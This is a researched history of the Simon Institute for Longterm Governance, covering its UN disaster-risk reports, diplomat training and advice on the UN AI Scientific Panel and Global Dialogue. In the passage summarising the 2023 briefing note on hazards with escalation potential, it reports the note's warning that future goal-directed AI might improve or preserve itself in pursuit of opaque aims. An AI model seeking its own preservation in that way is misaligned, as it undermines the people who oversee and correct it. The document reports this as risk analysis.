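# The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and Geneva's international AI organisations

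## Founding in Geneva and first work with UN agencies, 2021 to 2023

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) is a non-profit think tank in Geneva. It works on international cooperation over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Its staff research how states might govern such systems together, teach diplomats about them, and connect technical researchers with policymakers. Konrad Seifert and Maxime Stauffer founded SI in 2021 with the wider purpose of helping the UN system reduce global catastrophic risks of every kind.

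Stauffer and Seifert met while studying international relations in 2014. A year later they started Effective Altruism Geneva, a local group of the movement that tries to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good. *Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) announced the new institute on that movement's online forum. They named it after Herbert Simon (1916–2001), a political scientist, psychologist, economist and computer scientist who won the Turing Award and the Nobel Prize in economics. Simon formalised bounded rationality, the idea that people make decisions under cognitive limits, and the founders wanted to help policymakers decide better within those limits.

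### Who can decide on AI in Geneva

States make the decisions in Geneva's UN negotiations. Almost every government keeps a permanent mission in the city, a diplomatic office to the UN whose staff negotiate on instructions from their capital. For example, delegates hold talks on autonomous weapons there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, called the "epicentre" of intergovernmental discussion on the subject in 2023. Researchers at the nearby UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) study military AI and can inform the delegates, but they have no vote.

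Among the UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) comes closest to making rules. Governments and companies agree on technical standards there, though these are not binding until a country writes them into law. Its work on AI is mostly bringing people together. It leads AI for Good, a year-round platform with a summit in Geneva, and it set up a group with the World Health Organization to examine AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, an overview by the Geneva digital policy observatory Digital Watch. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) advises governments and tracks their progress on a voluntary disaster agreement. Independent institutes such as SI have no formal power. DiploFoundation, another of these institutes, trains diplomats and builds AI tools for them.

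A small non-profit can still take part in UN work. UN bodies invite written contributions to their reviews and negotiations, and UNDRR runs an online platform where companies, charities and universities can report their work on disaster risk. These channels probably bring little influence by themselves. It helps more to offer something officials need, such as training or research, alongside an institution they already trust. SI's founders did this from the start, running their training with the UN Institute for Training and Research, the Swiss mission and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface. Stauffer also worked at the Interface, which links researchers to international organisations.

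### The founders' plan and its critics

In their theory of change, Stauffer and Seifert argued that civilisation can flourish in the long term only if humanity anticipates and reduces catastrophic risks, and that policymaking, in governments and international organisations, is the most influential way people coordinate around explicit values. They saw four ways to improve it: public narratives could include future generations, institutions could represent them, policy agendas could cover unlikely but extreme risks, and officials could reason better under uncertainty. SI would work on the fourth to build the capacity for the other three. This meant training policymakers, building a community of like-minded civil servants and researchers in Geneva, and studying how policy gets made. None of the first projects concerned AI; an early one was a table-top exercise on pandemics for people whose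 work related to the Biological Weapons Convention.

The step from better reasoning to better policy is the hardest to test, because diplomats who have learned to think clearly about uncertainty still vote as their governments instruct.

Most organisations with similar aims worked on national policy in the United States or Britain, which the founders saw as a reason to work elsewhere. Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good. Every country benefits whether or not it contributes, so each is tempted to leave the effort to others. Nuclear war arises between countries, and pandemics need oversight across borders. The founders added that security concerns hinder national efforts, while international norms and standards shape what governments do at home.

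The founders chose Geneva for its UN offices, its diplomatic missions, and its policy events, which by their count draw more people each year than the city's 300,000 inhabitants. They also estimated that local foundations held $17 billion, almost all of it unavailable to anyone based elsewhere. They had lived in the city since 2014 and knew people there. About Brussels, the obvious alternative, they wrote only that they expected to support something similar there if SI proved its worth.

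They thought carefully about how the plan could do harm. Public attention can shift a political agenda, but it can also backfire on an organisation too small to handle the reaction. They worried about damaging their reputation, becoming politicised, and drifting from their values. They therefore planned to work through personal contacts in small groups, place their projects inside those of other organisations, and keep effective altruism out of the branding. They planned no policy recommendations or advocacy campaigns "in the foreseeable future". They also agreed that the governing board would decide in mid-March 2023, after 24 months, whether SI had succeeded.

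Readers on the forum were mostly friendly. Aaron Gertler praised the deadline but found some measures of success a bit fuzzy, and asked what would happen if the board's verdict was negative. Seifert conceded that SI had no baselines yet and said the board had full power to end the institute. Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist on the board, described its task as finding out whether the founders "are visionary, entirely naïve, or full of cognitive biases".

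A commenter posting as MichaelA, who leaned towards the founders' approach, objected that the post seemed to allow only two options, campaigning in public or slowly building capacity, when a group could also take specific proposals quietly to a few policymakers. Seifert answered that SI counted quiet advocacy as part of building capacity, and that its message would stay general for the time being because turning a recommendation into policy depends heavily on context.

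MichaelA also asked whether some windows for action might close soon, but did not personally believe that this justified rushing. Seifert thought it risky to hurry while nobody had fully worked-out policies to push, and feared that alarmism would destroy the little credibility SI had. Seifert wrote that most of SI's impact lay 5 to 20 years ahead.

Climate and civil rights campaigners seem to have created their own openings from outside. Seifert thought that public pressure makes politicians do whatever looks best at that moment, so it helps only once a good proposal is ready. To support working from inside, Seifert cited research, mostly from the United States, in which an advocacy campaign's success correlated with the advocates' connections and knowledge of institutions, but not with its budget. This evidence is suggestive at best, because well-connected advocates may also choose causes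 they can win. No one in the thread replied to MichaelA's last point, that voters influence UN delegates through their governments.

### Existential risk in the Sendai review

SI's first UN report was for the midterm review of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a voluntary agreement that UN member states adopted in 2015 and that runs until 2030. UNDRR's former head wrote in PreventionWeb's *The ethos of the Sendai Framework must continue to evolve* that the framework's core message is to stop trying to manage disasters after they occur, and instead to reduce existing risks and avoid creating new ones. The framework covers technological and biological hazards as well as natural ones, which gave SI an opening because governments had already agreed in principle to look at dangers from technology.

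UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023) is a 61-page thematic study for that review. It argues that technological development is making a global worst-case scenario more likely. It says the risks of new technologies used to be small beside their benefits but no longer are, because technology changes faster than risk governance can follow. The study focuses on AI and biotechnology as major drivers of this change, and warns of unintended effects, accidents and misuse. It also argues that existential risk falls within the Sendai Framework's scope.

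UNDRR lists only itself as the study's source. The credit to SI comes from Digital Watch's profile *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, which seems to rest largely on SI's own account and describes the study as the first UN report on its subject. No public record of a formal commission was found, though SI is unlikely to have delivered a thematic study for UNDRR's review without UNDRR's agreement.

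UNDRR had published the study online by 17 March 2023, about when the founders' two-year trial was due to end, and featured it on PreventionWeb, its knowledge-sharing site. According to Digital Watch, SI's staff also spoke at the review's high-level meeting and at the Global Platform for Disaster Risk Reduction, a large UN conference. In *Statement from Clarissa Rios Rojas on behalf of CSER*, Rios Rojas (2022) also raised existential risk at the same conference. CSER is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge. The study brought the idea into the review but did not commit any government to act.

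### Hazards with Escalation Potential

The next project started from the Hazard Information Profiles, a catalogue maintained by UNDRR and the International Science Council, a worldwide association of scientific bodies. The catalogue then covered 302 hazards, from floods to pesticides. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) examined which of these could grow into a global catastrophe. They set the threshold at the death of at least 10% of the world's population, or a recoverable change in humanity's trajectory. They estimated that COVID-19 had killed about 0.1%.

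Stauffer was the briefing note's lead author, and Seifert was one of six co-authors, with the others from UNDRR, the Council, CSER and University College London. UNDRR and the Council commissioned a background review to inform the note, according to Sundaram and Mani, who published the review in 2025 as *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*. SI paid for the note's literature review and expert survey. By July 2022, its funding included $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*. The note appeared under a UN imprint, but because SI helped to write and fund it, it is not a UN agency's independent confirmation of SI's concerns.

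For the survey, the team approached specialists from expert groups linked to UNDRR and used 254 responses. The team ranked hazards by how far respondents agreed that each could escalate. All 26 people who judged international armed conflict thought it could, while 38 said flash floods could and 39 said they could not. The ten hazards with the most agreement included deadly pandemics, nuclear weapons and, less predictably, harmful algal blooms. Some hazards received few judgements (the team excluded only those with fewer than five), so the exact ten matter less than the general pattern.

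AI was not among the 302 hazards, so it could not receive an agreement score like those supporting the ten. Respondents named it, along with climate change, as missing from the list, and Stauffer and colleagues treated both as processes that create or amplify other hazards. The case for including AI therefore rests on respondents' suggestions and the existing literature.

The note described AI as a general-purpose technology that can magnify dangers in many fields at once, while the ability to understand, audit and regulate it lags behind. It warned that misuse could bring more lethal pathogens, autonomous weapons, and stronger propaganda and cyberattacks, and that AI-driven decisions could accidentally escalate a crisis between states. Future goal-directed systems might learn to improve themselves or try to preserve themselves in pursuit of opaque aims. The note called AI a "primary driver"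 of existential and global catastrophic risk, and an existential risk in itself. This was strong language for a UN publication in 2023, when its examples of powerful systems were ChatGPT, DeepMind's Gato and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The note also concluded that institutions prepare for events of known frequency and manageable severity, and are unfit for worst cases.

Stauffer and colleagues published the note on 14 September 2023, and UNDRR followed it with two online discussions, the *Global Risk Dialogue* (2023). It held one on research on 13 November and one on governance a week later. Stauffer spoke at both. Paola Albrito, a UNDRR director, chaired the governance discussion, whose speakers included a health attaché from the US mission in Geneva and a manager from NASA's disasters programme.

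The note was also meant to influence the hazard list, which UNDRR and the Council began revising in 2023. UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) presents the revised list of 281 hazards, which 330 authors and reviewers worked on. It keeps the same eight broad types, none of them for AI, so any AI hazard would have to fall under a type such as "technological". No public record was found linking any change in the list to SI's work.

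### Two workshops and the turn to AI

In January 2023, while the UNDRR projects were under way, SI held its own workshop, Future-proofing the Multilateral System, for academics, civil society groups and people from international organisations. According to Digital Watch, they discussed how forecasting could inform work on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, how to manage risks from biotechnology and AI, and whether technical standards could bring national approaches to technology closer together.

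The meeting was probably one of three on "future-proofing the UN" that the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI) described in its 2023 submission to the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement on digital cooperation then being prepared. According to SI, participants in those discussions identified AI governance as an important focus for the compact. In September 2023, SI ran a foresight workshop with the UN Futures Lab Network, which promotes foresight methods across the UN. Participants considered how various frontier technologies might develop. No public record was found of what participants did as a result of either workshop.

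That same year SI narrowed its work to AI governance. SI says this is because AI is "one of the most consequential technologies of our time". The phrase appears in both Digital Watch's profile and EA Forum's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, so it is very likely SI's own. The stated reason does not explain why SI dropped biotechnology, which the Sendai study had treated as an equal concern. SI's work in the previous months may explain more, because people it asked about risk or the UN's future in general had singled out AI, both in the UNDRR survey and in SI's workshops. The survey's respondents had also singled out climate change, but many organisations in Geneva already worked on that, and very few were explaining frontier AI to diplomats.

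## Briefing diplomats and advising on the UN's AI negotiations, 2023 to 2025

SI teaches diplomats about AI. Digital Watch's profile of SI lists a three-part series of briefings for permanent missions in Geneva, and courses in English and French for missions in New York. SI's staff also demonstrate AI systems live and brief diplomats on single topics. They have run workshops to support the negotiations on two new UN bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

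### What a mission gains

Compute governance and benefit-sharing are two of the single topics covered. Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centres that developers need, which are easier to count than software. Benefit-sharing means giving countries without a large AI industry some of the gains, such as access to models or computing power. The two conflict when one government wants to restrict the chips that another hopes to receive. In 2025 the UN's negotiators wrote a clause on "high-performance computing", and a delegate who knows neither term will struggle to judge what such a clause would bring their country.

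Large foreign ministries can ask their own technical agencies about AI, but a small mission may have only a handful of diplomats who each cover several subjects, and nobody in the capital who specialises in AI. During the talks on the Panel and the Dialogue, those diplomats had to read a first draft and four revisions in about four months. Courses in French probably help francophone African missions most, because so much AI research appears only in English.

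No public record was found of how many missions attended SI's training, or of any delegation that changed its position afterwards. When SI visited the San Francisco Bay Area, its hosts wrote in their invitation, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, that diplomats respect SI for its "neutral facilitation", but they were promoting an event, so this is weak evidence. SI also had its own recommendations for the texts its students were negotiating. A course can still be fair in that case, but the teacher decides which dangers and options delegates hear about first.

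Missions can also get training from other organisations. DiploFoundation runs the Geneva Internet Platform, a Swiss-supported centre for digital policy that also produces Digital Watch. Diplo's annual report for 2024 (Diplo, 2025) lists a course for diplomats in Geneva called Policy Meets Tech, along with training in cyber diplomacy and digital commerce. Another Diplo report lists a course on digital governance for diplomats in New York. Diplo's courses cover a much wider range than SI's. The UN Institute for Training and Research (UNITAR), SI's partner in 2021, teaches missions about the ethics of AI and its uses in diplomats' own work, according to its *Multilateral Diplomacy*.

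The Geneva Graduate Institute, a university of international affairs, teaches mainly through degrees and executive courses, which take longer than a delegate has between drafts of a negotiating text. A search found no public record of a briefing series there like SI's. The nearest equivalent is probably the *Oxford AI Diplomacy Lab* in Britain, a new programme from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative to strengthen diplomats' ability to govern frontier AI.

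### Foundation models and the Global Digital Compact

In 2021 the founders of the Simon Institute (SI) planned to make no policy recommendations for the foreseeable future, but about two years later they made four to the UN in a submission to the Global Digital Compact. The submission, *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, focused on foundation models, which are large AI models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers train on very broad data and can then adapt to many tasks. SI had read what other organisations had submitted by 31 January 2023 and chose this subject partly to complement those submissions.

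SI argued that developers grow these systems more than they design them. More computing power gives a model new abilities, but nobody can predict which ones. Even its engineers do not know how it reaches its conclusions, and they cannot reliably align it with human values. SI said that bias, surveillance, misinformation and a future loss of human control all stem from developers' lack of accountability and from a lack of interpretability tools, which are methods for seeing how a model works inside. People with quite different fears about AI could therefore support the same remedies. This argument is a good way to build a coalition, but it is overstated, because a government could use a fully understood system for surveillance.

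The first of SI's four requests was for the UN to build its own expertise. SI suggested scholarships for people from low- and middle-income countries to visit AI centres such as Beijing, San Francisco and London, and AI forecasters for the planned UN Futures Lab. It also wanted independent auditors of AI systems to coordinate through an international forum, modelled on one that nuclear regulators have at the International Atomic Energy Agency. It asked for governments and companies to report AI incidents in compatible formats, with protection for whistleblowers. Finally, it wanted standards bodies to agree on safety standards that are compatible across countries without being uniform.

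SI called audits a "win-win" because companies are eager to prove that they can be trusted, but this reasoning assumes that the companies expect to pass. The submission also described Anthropic's Constitutional AI as a set of hard-coded rules, which is wrong. Anthropic trains a model to judge its answers against written principles, and the model can still break them.

SI also took part in a joint submission. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, organised it with 41 people from 25 organisations.

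Governments received the Compact's first full draft in April 2024, and SI wrote a seven-page response. SebastianSchmidt (2024) summarised it for readers of the effective altruism forum in *Release of UN's draft related to the governance of AI*. SI praised the draft for proposing four new bodies or mechanisms and for using existing ones where it could. It wanted the text to distinguish narrow AI from advanced AI, so that governments could make advanced systems safe without slowing access to the rest. It also asked for red lines, meaning thresholds of unacceptable risk, and for recognition of what the Global South contributes to the AI supply chain. SI objected that the draft did not specify where and how governments would make decisions about AI. According to Digital Watch, SI responded to several versions of the text during 2024, but no public copy of its later responses was found.

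UN member states adopted the Compact in September 2024 and agreed in it to create the Panel and the Dialogue. SI had asked for neither in its 2023 submission.

### The negotiation of resolution 79/325

The Compact did not settle who would sit on the Panel or who would choose its members. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led talks on this in New York from January 2025, which may be one reason SI taught missions there as well as in Geneva. Outside organisations could send written comments in the first two weeks of February and join a consultation on 18 February, according to eTrade for all's *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

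The ambassadors redesigned the Panel twice. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes their draft of 19 March, in which the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts and the General Assembly would elect a separate advisory committee of 40. In May they proposed a single panel of 40, chosen by a committee of 20. States would nominate half of that committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains that governments would also discuss the Panel's work twice a year in a new Plenary on AI.

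By 4 June the ambassadors had dropped the committee and the plenary. In their second revision, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General would recommend 40 people for the Panel and the General Assembly would appoint them. Later in June the ambassadors excluded military AI, barred UN employees from the Panel and required candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*.

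These changes came out of a dispute about how far governments should be able to steer the scientists. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. He writes that the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Oweke was a party to the dispute, but statements at the adoption fit his account. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said their "considerable flexibility" did not mean they had given up their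 priorities.

Both sides had a reasonable case. Governments are more likely to use findings they helped produce, and the usual example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line. But that procedure is slow, and AI changes too fast for a report that takes six years. Critics have also accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach a compromise.

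In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a group of civil society organisations and individuals asked for safeguards against companies as well as states. In June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) said the May draft had important improvements but reported serious concerns about whether the two bodies would be transparent and effective.

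The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, with at most two from any one country or employer. They write an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and doesn't need government approval. The Panel's co-chairs hear states' views in the Assembly up to twice a year. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York, and first met alongside the AI for Good summit in July 2026.

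Developing countries did gain a concession on nominations. The June draft required the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to candidates whom states put forward. The United Nations draft of 17 July lacked that clause, but the final resolution restored it.

The safeguards against companies are weaker. Candidates must disclose their interests, but they may work for an AI developer, and by Oweke's count, four of the 40 members have their main job at a large American technology firm. The resolution also encourages companies, among others, to help fund the Panel and the Dialogue, provided the contributions are public. The Panel's preliminary report warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them, according to Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*.

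The negotiators also left the Panel's working methods open. Oweke attributes this to political expediency, saying that governments adopted a vague text because they could not agree on principles. The experts therefore had to invent their own rules while writing their first report.

### Comparing the advice with the outcome

Digital Watch mentions an SI report on "structural considerations" for the Panel and the Dialogue but gives no title, and no public copy was found, so SI's own design recommendations cannot be compared with the resolution. The closest published substitute is *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, August 2024), whose 24 authors include Seifert and Stauffer. The paper warns that authorship does not imply agreement with every point, so its proposals may not be SI's.

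They argued that no single report could be quick, rigorous and politically accepted at once. They therefore said the UN should work slowly and closely with governments, while independent scientists wrote a separate annual report on advanced AI, preferably for another organisation.

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, written for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a single body with two levels. A committee of experts with no direct ties to industry or government would write the text, and a council of 40 member states would sit above it. The council could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds vote, but any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote.

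| | Pouget and colleagues | Morse and colleagues | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' role in the report | Produce it together with scientists | A council of 40 states can amend it and must approve it | No approval; states give their views in the Assembly |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | Every year | Every year |
| Subject | A wide range of risks and benefits | Risks, impacts, access and development | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |

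All three designs cover a broad range of subjects. This is weak evidence of influence, because many governments cared at least as much about AI's benefits as about its dangers, and Pouget and colleagues expected the scope to be a compromise between them.

The Oxford proposal matches the resolution on timing, but the ambassadors' March draft already included an annual report, and Morse and colleagues revised their paper in April to reflect that draft. Both papers recommended more government involvement than the Assembly accepted. The two papers are also not independent, since Robert Trager of Oxford helped write both.

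Influence is more plausible in the selection of experts. In April, Morse and colleagues suggested that the Secretary-General draw up a list for states to approve, and in June the ambassadors adopted a similar procedure. The timing is consistent with influence, but the UN fills other posts in much the same way, and the procedure was an obvious compromise after two complicated drafts.

Even identical wording may not show that a proposal influenced the resolution. CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, proposed that the Panel "promote" scientific "understanding" where the March draft had it provide assessments. The final resolution establishes the Panel "to promote scientific understanding", but governments had already used that phrase in the Compact in 2024.

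The same caution applies to SI's training. Between 4 June and 17 July, the ambassadors expanded a brief mention of "capacity gaps" into a clause on access to AI applications and high-performance computing for developing countries. SI had briefed missions on closely related subjects, but the developing countries' bloc called capacity-building a core priority and would surely have pressed for the clause without SI's briefings.

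Many others also gave advice. According to Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?*, 123 member states took part in the consultations, as did companies such as Google and Microsoft. In a letter published by the United Nations (2025), the ambassadors wrote that they had based their first outline on states' contributions while "considering" the consultation with everyone else. An idea from SI therefore had the best chance of being adopted if a delegation took it up, and the delegation would then have presented it as its own. SI also advises individual policymakers in private, according to Digital Watch, and outsiders can check little of that advice.

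Better evidence would start with a dated SI document containing an unusual proposal that appears in no earlier draft and in nobody else's submission. The case would be stronger with a record of a delegation making the same proposal soon afterwards, or with confirmation of its source from a delegate or one of the two ambassadors. To assess the training, someone could compare missions that attended with similar ones that did not, asking each group before and after the course what it wanted from the text.

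## The ITU, AI for Good and the UN Global Dialogue, 2025 to 2026

While ambassadors in New York negotiated over the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025, the ITU held its own AI Governance Dialogue in Geneva on 10 July, during the AI for Good summit. Ministers joined more than ten thousand other participants from 169 countries, according to the ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The co-chairs turned the discussions into "Ten Pillars for AI Governance", which the ITU thought the UN's Global Dialogue could use.

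### Who advised the ITU

In the report's acknowledgements, the ITU names one group of outside researchers to thank, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and people who worked with Trager. They advised on the AI Governance Dialogue for months, and Trager moderated its lunch and other sessions at the summit. Sumaya Nur Adan led the drafting of the report's white paper, with help from several Oxford researchers. The white paper covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, as well as jobs, technical standards and unofficial diplomacy. The ITU's relationship with the Oxford researchers was at least a year old by then, since the ITU's report on the 2024 summit, *AI Governance Day*, lists an Oxford paper on regulating AI through cloud companies.

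The acknowledgements do not name SI, but Stauffer is among some 200 lunch guests listed in AI for Good's *AI Governance Dialogue roundtable lunch*, which the ITU published. Other guests included Kamal Kishore, the head of UNDRR, and staff from several AI safety organisations. A search found no other link between SI and the ITU from before 2026. It found no SI session or paper at the ITU and no sign that SI had joined as a member, although only the ITU's own membership list could confirm whether it had.

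SI's subject was on the programme of the 2025 summit. In *Governing advanced AI in practice*, Acosta describes a panel there with speakers from the European Commission, Tsinghua University, the messaging service Signal, the Frontier Model Forum (an association of leading AI developers) and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The ITU may have preferred a university team that could write a long paper and moderate sessions. SI was also supporting the New York negotiations at the time. Stauffer and Seifert had written a paper with Trager in 2024, so some of their ideas may have reached the ITU through Oxford, but no public record of this was found.

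### Three meetings in one week

In July 2026 AI for Good shared Geneva's Palexpo convention centre with the first Global Dialogue and the WSIS Forum. The Forum follows up the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN conference of the early 2000s on spreading digital technology. *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026), a briefing for parliaments by the Inter-Parliamentary Union and its partners, predicted that the week's frameworks and standards would set the terms for national AI laws. That was optimistic, because none of the three meetings could make binding rules.

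The organisers and dates below come from *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026). The attendance figure for the Dialogue comes from *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), and the AI for Good figure comes from the Geneva Graduate Institute (2026).

| Meeting | Who ran it | Attendance | What it could do |
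|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, 6–7 July | The UN, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs | Over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries | Discuss cooperation and share practices |
| AI for Good, 7–10 July | The ITU, with about 50 UN bodies and Switzerland | Over 12,000 people from 177 countries | Launch projects and prepare work on standards |
| WSIS Forum, 6–10 July | The ITU, UNESCO, the UN Development Programme and UN Trade and Development | No figure found | Plan and track progress on the goals of the original summit |

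Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN member states took part in the Dialogue. The EU's figure suggests that some did not attend, though all could have.

The ITU had a part in the Dialogue and the other two meetings. Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, who was chairing, thanked it for its help, according to the UN transcript *Setting the Scene*. At AI for Good, the ITU also gave companies a more permanent role through its new AI for Good Global Commission, which has about 44 members, including presidents, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic. At its first meeting, on 8 July, the commission made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

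Before the Dialogue, the UN ran six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The speeches were similarly divided. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for common safety standards and guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. A White House adviser spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

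This ranking is a practical problem for SI, which wants governments to act on the dangers of frontier AI. Many of the diplomats it hopes to persuade came to Geneva mainly to ask for computing power, training and investment.

### The side event with Tsinghua University

SI tried to connect the two concerns at its own meeting on 6 July, an official side event of the Dialogue held with Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), a research centre in Beijing. The theme was "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", with a focus on how scientists from different countries could work together to make global evidence useful in local conditions. Nearly 200 people from governments, international organisations, universities, companies and civil society attended, according to I-AIIG (2026), and 18 other organisations helped arrange it.

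The speakers included two diplomats, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, and Shen Jian, China's deputy ambassador to the UN in Geneva. Two members of the Scientific Panel also spoke: Maria Ressa, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who co-chairs it, and Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Other speakers were Stuart Russell, a computer science professor at Berkeley; Xue Lan, a policy professor and the dean of I-AIIG; Stephen Clare, lead writer of the international scientific report on advanced AI's safety; and Urvashi Aneja, who co-chairs a Global South network on trustworthy AI. Renata Dwan, who directs SI's work on tech diplomacy, spoke for SI.

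Xue argued that international collaboration has long driven technological progress and that AI safety needs it too. Geopolitical tension should not get in the way, and to exclude researchers because of their nationality goes against the values of science. Xue made three proposals:

- Scientists should defend the principles of openness and mutual trust.
- Countries should set up "safe zones" for joint work in fields that serve everyone, such as AI safety.
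- Governments and institutions should spend more on research partnerships and exchanges, especially with developing countries.

Xue also wanted national AI safety institutes to work together more closely, partly so that countries actually apply safety standards.

Chinese researchers would gain a lot from these proposals, since the United States restricts exports of advanced technology to China. But a dangerous AI system could harm people in any country, so each side benefits if the other's safety research is good. It is difficult to decide what belongs in a safe zone. For example, a test of how well a model can plan a cyberattack also lets its developers measure their progress in making it better at cyberattacks. Research on how to report accidents would be easier to share.

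Russell argued that companies should innovate within a "safe envelope" of internationally agreed limits on how AI systems may behave. Developers could build anything within those limits, which would leave room for the economic benefits that many governments want. But countries would have to agree on the limits, and neither the Dialogue nor the Panel has the power to check that developers respect them.

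Ressa stressed that governance urgently needs to catch up with what AI can do. Song thought this would happen faster if scientists worked more closely with industry, because companies can give researchers access to frontier systems, computing power and practical evidence. The Panel would benefit from such access, but critics already thought the Panel relied too much on developers' evidence. Companies can also withdraw access, so closer collaboration could make the scientists more dependent on them.

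According to I-AIIG, the speakers agreed that scientists understand AI's risks much better than before, and that turning this evidence into effective governance will take more international collaboration. Almost anyone at the Dialogue could have accepted both points. I-AIIG reports no agreement on the harder questions of which limits to set and who would enforce them.

I-AIIG's account is also one host's view of its own event. It gives Xue several paragraphs and three other speakers a sentence each. Russell belongs to I-AIIG's academic committee, so two of these four speakers have ties to the institute. The account does not report what Dwan, Thigo, Shen, Aneja or Clare argued, and it mentions no disagreement. A search found no account from SI or the UN, so SI's own argument at its event is not on record.

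The list of speakers is better evidence of what SI can do than the points of agreement. SI and I-AIIG brought together a Chinese diplomat, a Kenyan envoy, a leading AI scientist from Berkeley and a co-chair of the UN's Panel on a day when all of them had other commitments. It is hard to tell how much of this was SI's doing, because I-AIIG has good connections of its own. Two days later, I-AIIG held a closed-door roundtable on frontier AI in Geneva with a different partner, the International AI Governance Association, according to another I-AIIG (2026) report. Xue and Stauffer were both on the guest list for the ITU's lunch in 2025, but with 200 people there, this is weak evidence that they planned anything at it.

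The "official" label did not make the event unusual either. *From AI Governance Evidence to Local Readiness* (Alouane, 2026) describes another official side event, held the same day by the organisation EuroMedAI, on how AI governance could narrow the digital divide.

### At the State of Geneva's stand

SI also had a place at AI for Good that week, though on the cantonal government's stand. State of Geneva's *AI diplomacy* (2026) announced a free lunchtime session with Julia Chen, an AI governance researcher at SI, and Nina Frey of the Swiss foreign ministry. Maude Morrison of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, was to moderate.

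A second listing, the State of Geneva's *Convening the Frontier*, has the same three speakers and is almost certainly for the same session. The listed topics are how existing institutions can keep pace with AI, what part companies should play in writing the rules, and what countries need in order to cooperate on safety and share the benefits. The speakers were also due to explain what Geneva can offer, and because the stand exists to promote Geneva, they were unlikely to conclude that the talks should be held elsewhere.

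Both pages are announcements, and no account of the speakers' remarks was found. The session still shows that the canton and the foreign ministry were willing to appear publicly with SI. It provides less evidence about the ITU, because the canton chose the speakers for its own stand.

### A forum without binding power

Resolution 79/325 created the Dialogue as a place to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. López also hoped for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*.

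Stauffer made the case for the UN route in *Interview with Maxime Stauffer* (Xiao, 2026), an interview with a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai. The centre posted it in March 2026, but it seems to have taken place in late 2025. Stauffer argued that rich countries had driven most earlier efforts, such as the British AI safety summit and the G7's work, and that UN efforts are more legitimate because every country belongs to the UN. Stauffer also argued that governments increasingly treat dialogue as something for countries that already agree, although they need it most when trust is low. Stauffer thought Geneva could help because it is relatively neutral and most countries already have diplomats there. SI has an interest in that conclusion, though most countries do have diplomatic missions in Geneva.

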